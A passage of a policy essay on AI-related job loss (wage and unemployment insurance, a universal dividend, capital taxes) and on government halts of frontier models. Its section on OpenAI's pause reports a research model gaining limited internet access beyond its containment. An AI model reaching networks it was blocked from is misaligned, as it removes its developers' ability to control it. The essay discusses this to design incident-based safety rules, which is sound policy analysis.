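| Payment | Half of the lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year |
| Duration | Two years |
| Cost | About $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker |

The paralegal from the earlier example moves from a $35-an-hour job to one in a shop at $18, losing about $35,000 a year if both jobs are full time. Half of that is more than $17,000, but the cap limits the payment to $10,000. Adjusted for inflation since 2005, the cap would be roughly $17,000, so a plan on those terms would now replace almost half the loss.

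The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that an American program for workers displaced by trade raised their chance of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Anthropic also finds the American results promising but notes that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

In a very large shock, wage insurance would fail more because of who qualifies than because of its cost. If ten times as many people claimed it as the 2005 plan expected, it would still cost only $250 per worker per year. But it pays nothing to people who can't find another job, and they need the most help.

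Unemployment insurance has the opposite problem. It covers people without work, but it could become very expensive. If unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, about 17 million more Americans would be out of work. Paying each of them $450 a week for a year would cost almost $400 billion. States normally fund regular benefits through payroll taxes on employers, who would have fewer employees to pay taxes on.

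Regular benefits are also temporary and require people to look for work. One reader of The Argument objected that this makes little sense if AI can do every job for less than it costs to feed and house a person. Dropping the time limit and the search requirement would help those who had once held a job, but not students who graduated too late to get one. The reader pointed out that covering these students too would turn unemployment insurance into a universal basic income.

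A national trigger is therefore still useful for deciding how long insurance lasts and whom it covers, even if it isn't needed to start the first payment. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* combines a national unemployment insurance system, whose benefits would expand automatically, with federal wage insurance.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) suggests another combination: insurance that helps displaced workers into new jobs, and a small dividend for everyone that the government could raise if jobs became permanently scarce. At $10 a month, the dividend would cost about $41 billion a year for 340 million people. Starting small would let the government learn how to pay everyone and find the errors before the sums grew, though $41 billion seems a lot to spend on payments too small to help much. Raising the dividend to $500 a month would then mean changing one number in the payment system,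 but Congress would have to find about $2 trillion a year.

### Taxes on capital

Taxes that apply whether or not AI causes unemployment could fund a very large response. In August 2026, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings recommended broadly revising how the United States taxes income from capital, which comes from things people own rather than from work. Leddy reports that they expect AI's gains to go disproportionately to capital, which the government already taxes more lightly than labor.

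Suppose the government takes 30 percent of income from work and 20 percent of income from capital. If AI shifts $1.5 trillion a year from wages to profits, the government loses $150 billion annually, just as more people need its help. If it taxed both at the same rate, the shift wouldn't reduce revenue. The government wouldn't have to prove that AI was responsible or choose a threshold, and revenue would grow with any overall gain in income. The House bill's sliding tax, by contrast, depends on unemployment and applies only to AI companies.

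The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group, took a similar position the same month. Leddy reports that ITEP wants to tax at least some of the wealth from AI as it accrues or when heirs receive it. Under current law, an investor generally owes no tax on a share's rise in value until selling it. If a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion and the founder dies without selling, the heirs can sell them without owing income tax on that gain. Taxing gains each year would raise money in years when share prices rose, but would raise much less, or require refunds, when they fell.

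ITEP would also limit companies' use of tax havens and change depreciation rules so that the tax code treats AI and labor roughly alike. Companies can now deduct the full cost of much equipment in the year they buy it. The Tax Foundation, which favors low and neutral taxes, wants to keep that deduction and tax the resulting profits instead. Companies can deduct wages immediately too, so the deduction alone doesn't favor machines. But employers owe payroll taxes on wages and not on computers, which partly supports ITEP's view that the tax code favors AI over labor.

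Unlike a triggered tax, a permanent one would still apply if AI turned out to be less important than expected, and some investors would respond to the higher rates by investing less or moving their money abroad. The reforms would be easier to defend if they made sense without AI, as Brookings and ITEP think they do. But Congress has argued about capital taxes for decades, and a crisis might be over before it agreed. The taxes also would not determine who receives the money they raise, so they would have to accompany insurance or some other program. A public fund created in advance could fill the same role, though its income would depend on fewer companies.

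### The June 2026 withdrawal

Officials can also act without a predefined trigger. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) examines an American example. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

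Export controls let the government move quickly. In August 2022, officials told Nvidia it needed a license to sell two of its chips to China, effective immediately. Withdrawing a model can also work quickly, as long as nobody has downloaded its weights.

The reason for the order is harder to establish. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants written rules for frontier AI, complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers therefore can't tell which test result would lead to another order, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

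A written rule might not have been faster, but it could have put the decision before the release. Officials would have tested the models during the 30 days of early access and compared the results with a published threshold. Anthropic would have known which safeguards it needed, and customers wouldn't have lost models they had begun to use. The same threshold would have applied to competitors. But the rule could have missed the danger if officials were worried about something its drafters hadn't foreseen.

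### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's 11-day pause began on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It shows that discretion can lead to a pause when fixed triggers might not. The problem was a failure of containment rather than a new ability, so a capability threshold wouldn't necessarily have triggered a pause. Amodei's proposed waiting period wouldn't have applied either, because it starts only after a developer has trained a better model.

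A rule for such cases would use an incident as its indicator. The draft from Obernolte and Trahan contains a possible definition, which counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, but the draft doesn't use that definition to order a halt. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the September incident, as OpenAI described it, caused neither.

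The draft's definition would be too broad for an automatic halt, because it also includes any failure of a model's safeguards. Users get past misuse filters fairly often, so a developer that stopped all training each time would rarely be able to train models. A workable rule might require a halt only when a model gains access to a network or system that its developer had blocked it from using.

That rule probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's training any sooner. It would mainly have required OpenAI to show an outside body that it had fixed the containment before training resumed. OpenAI decided to resume on its own, though it later described the changes. A law would also have required a competitor to stop after a similar incident, even if its executives preferred to continue.

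Governments could combine a written rule with some discretion. The rule would set the cases in which a halt is compulsory, and officials could order a halt in other emergencies if they published their reasons within a week. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it. Under those terms, the June order to Anthropic would have ended before it needed an extension, but the public would have learned the reason for it by June 19.
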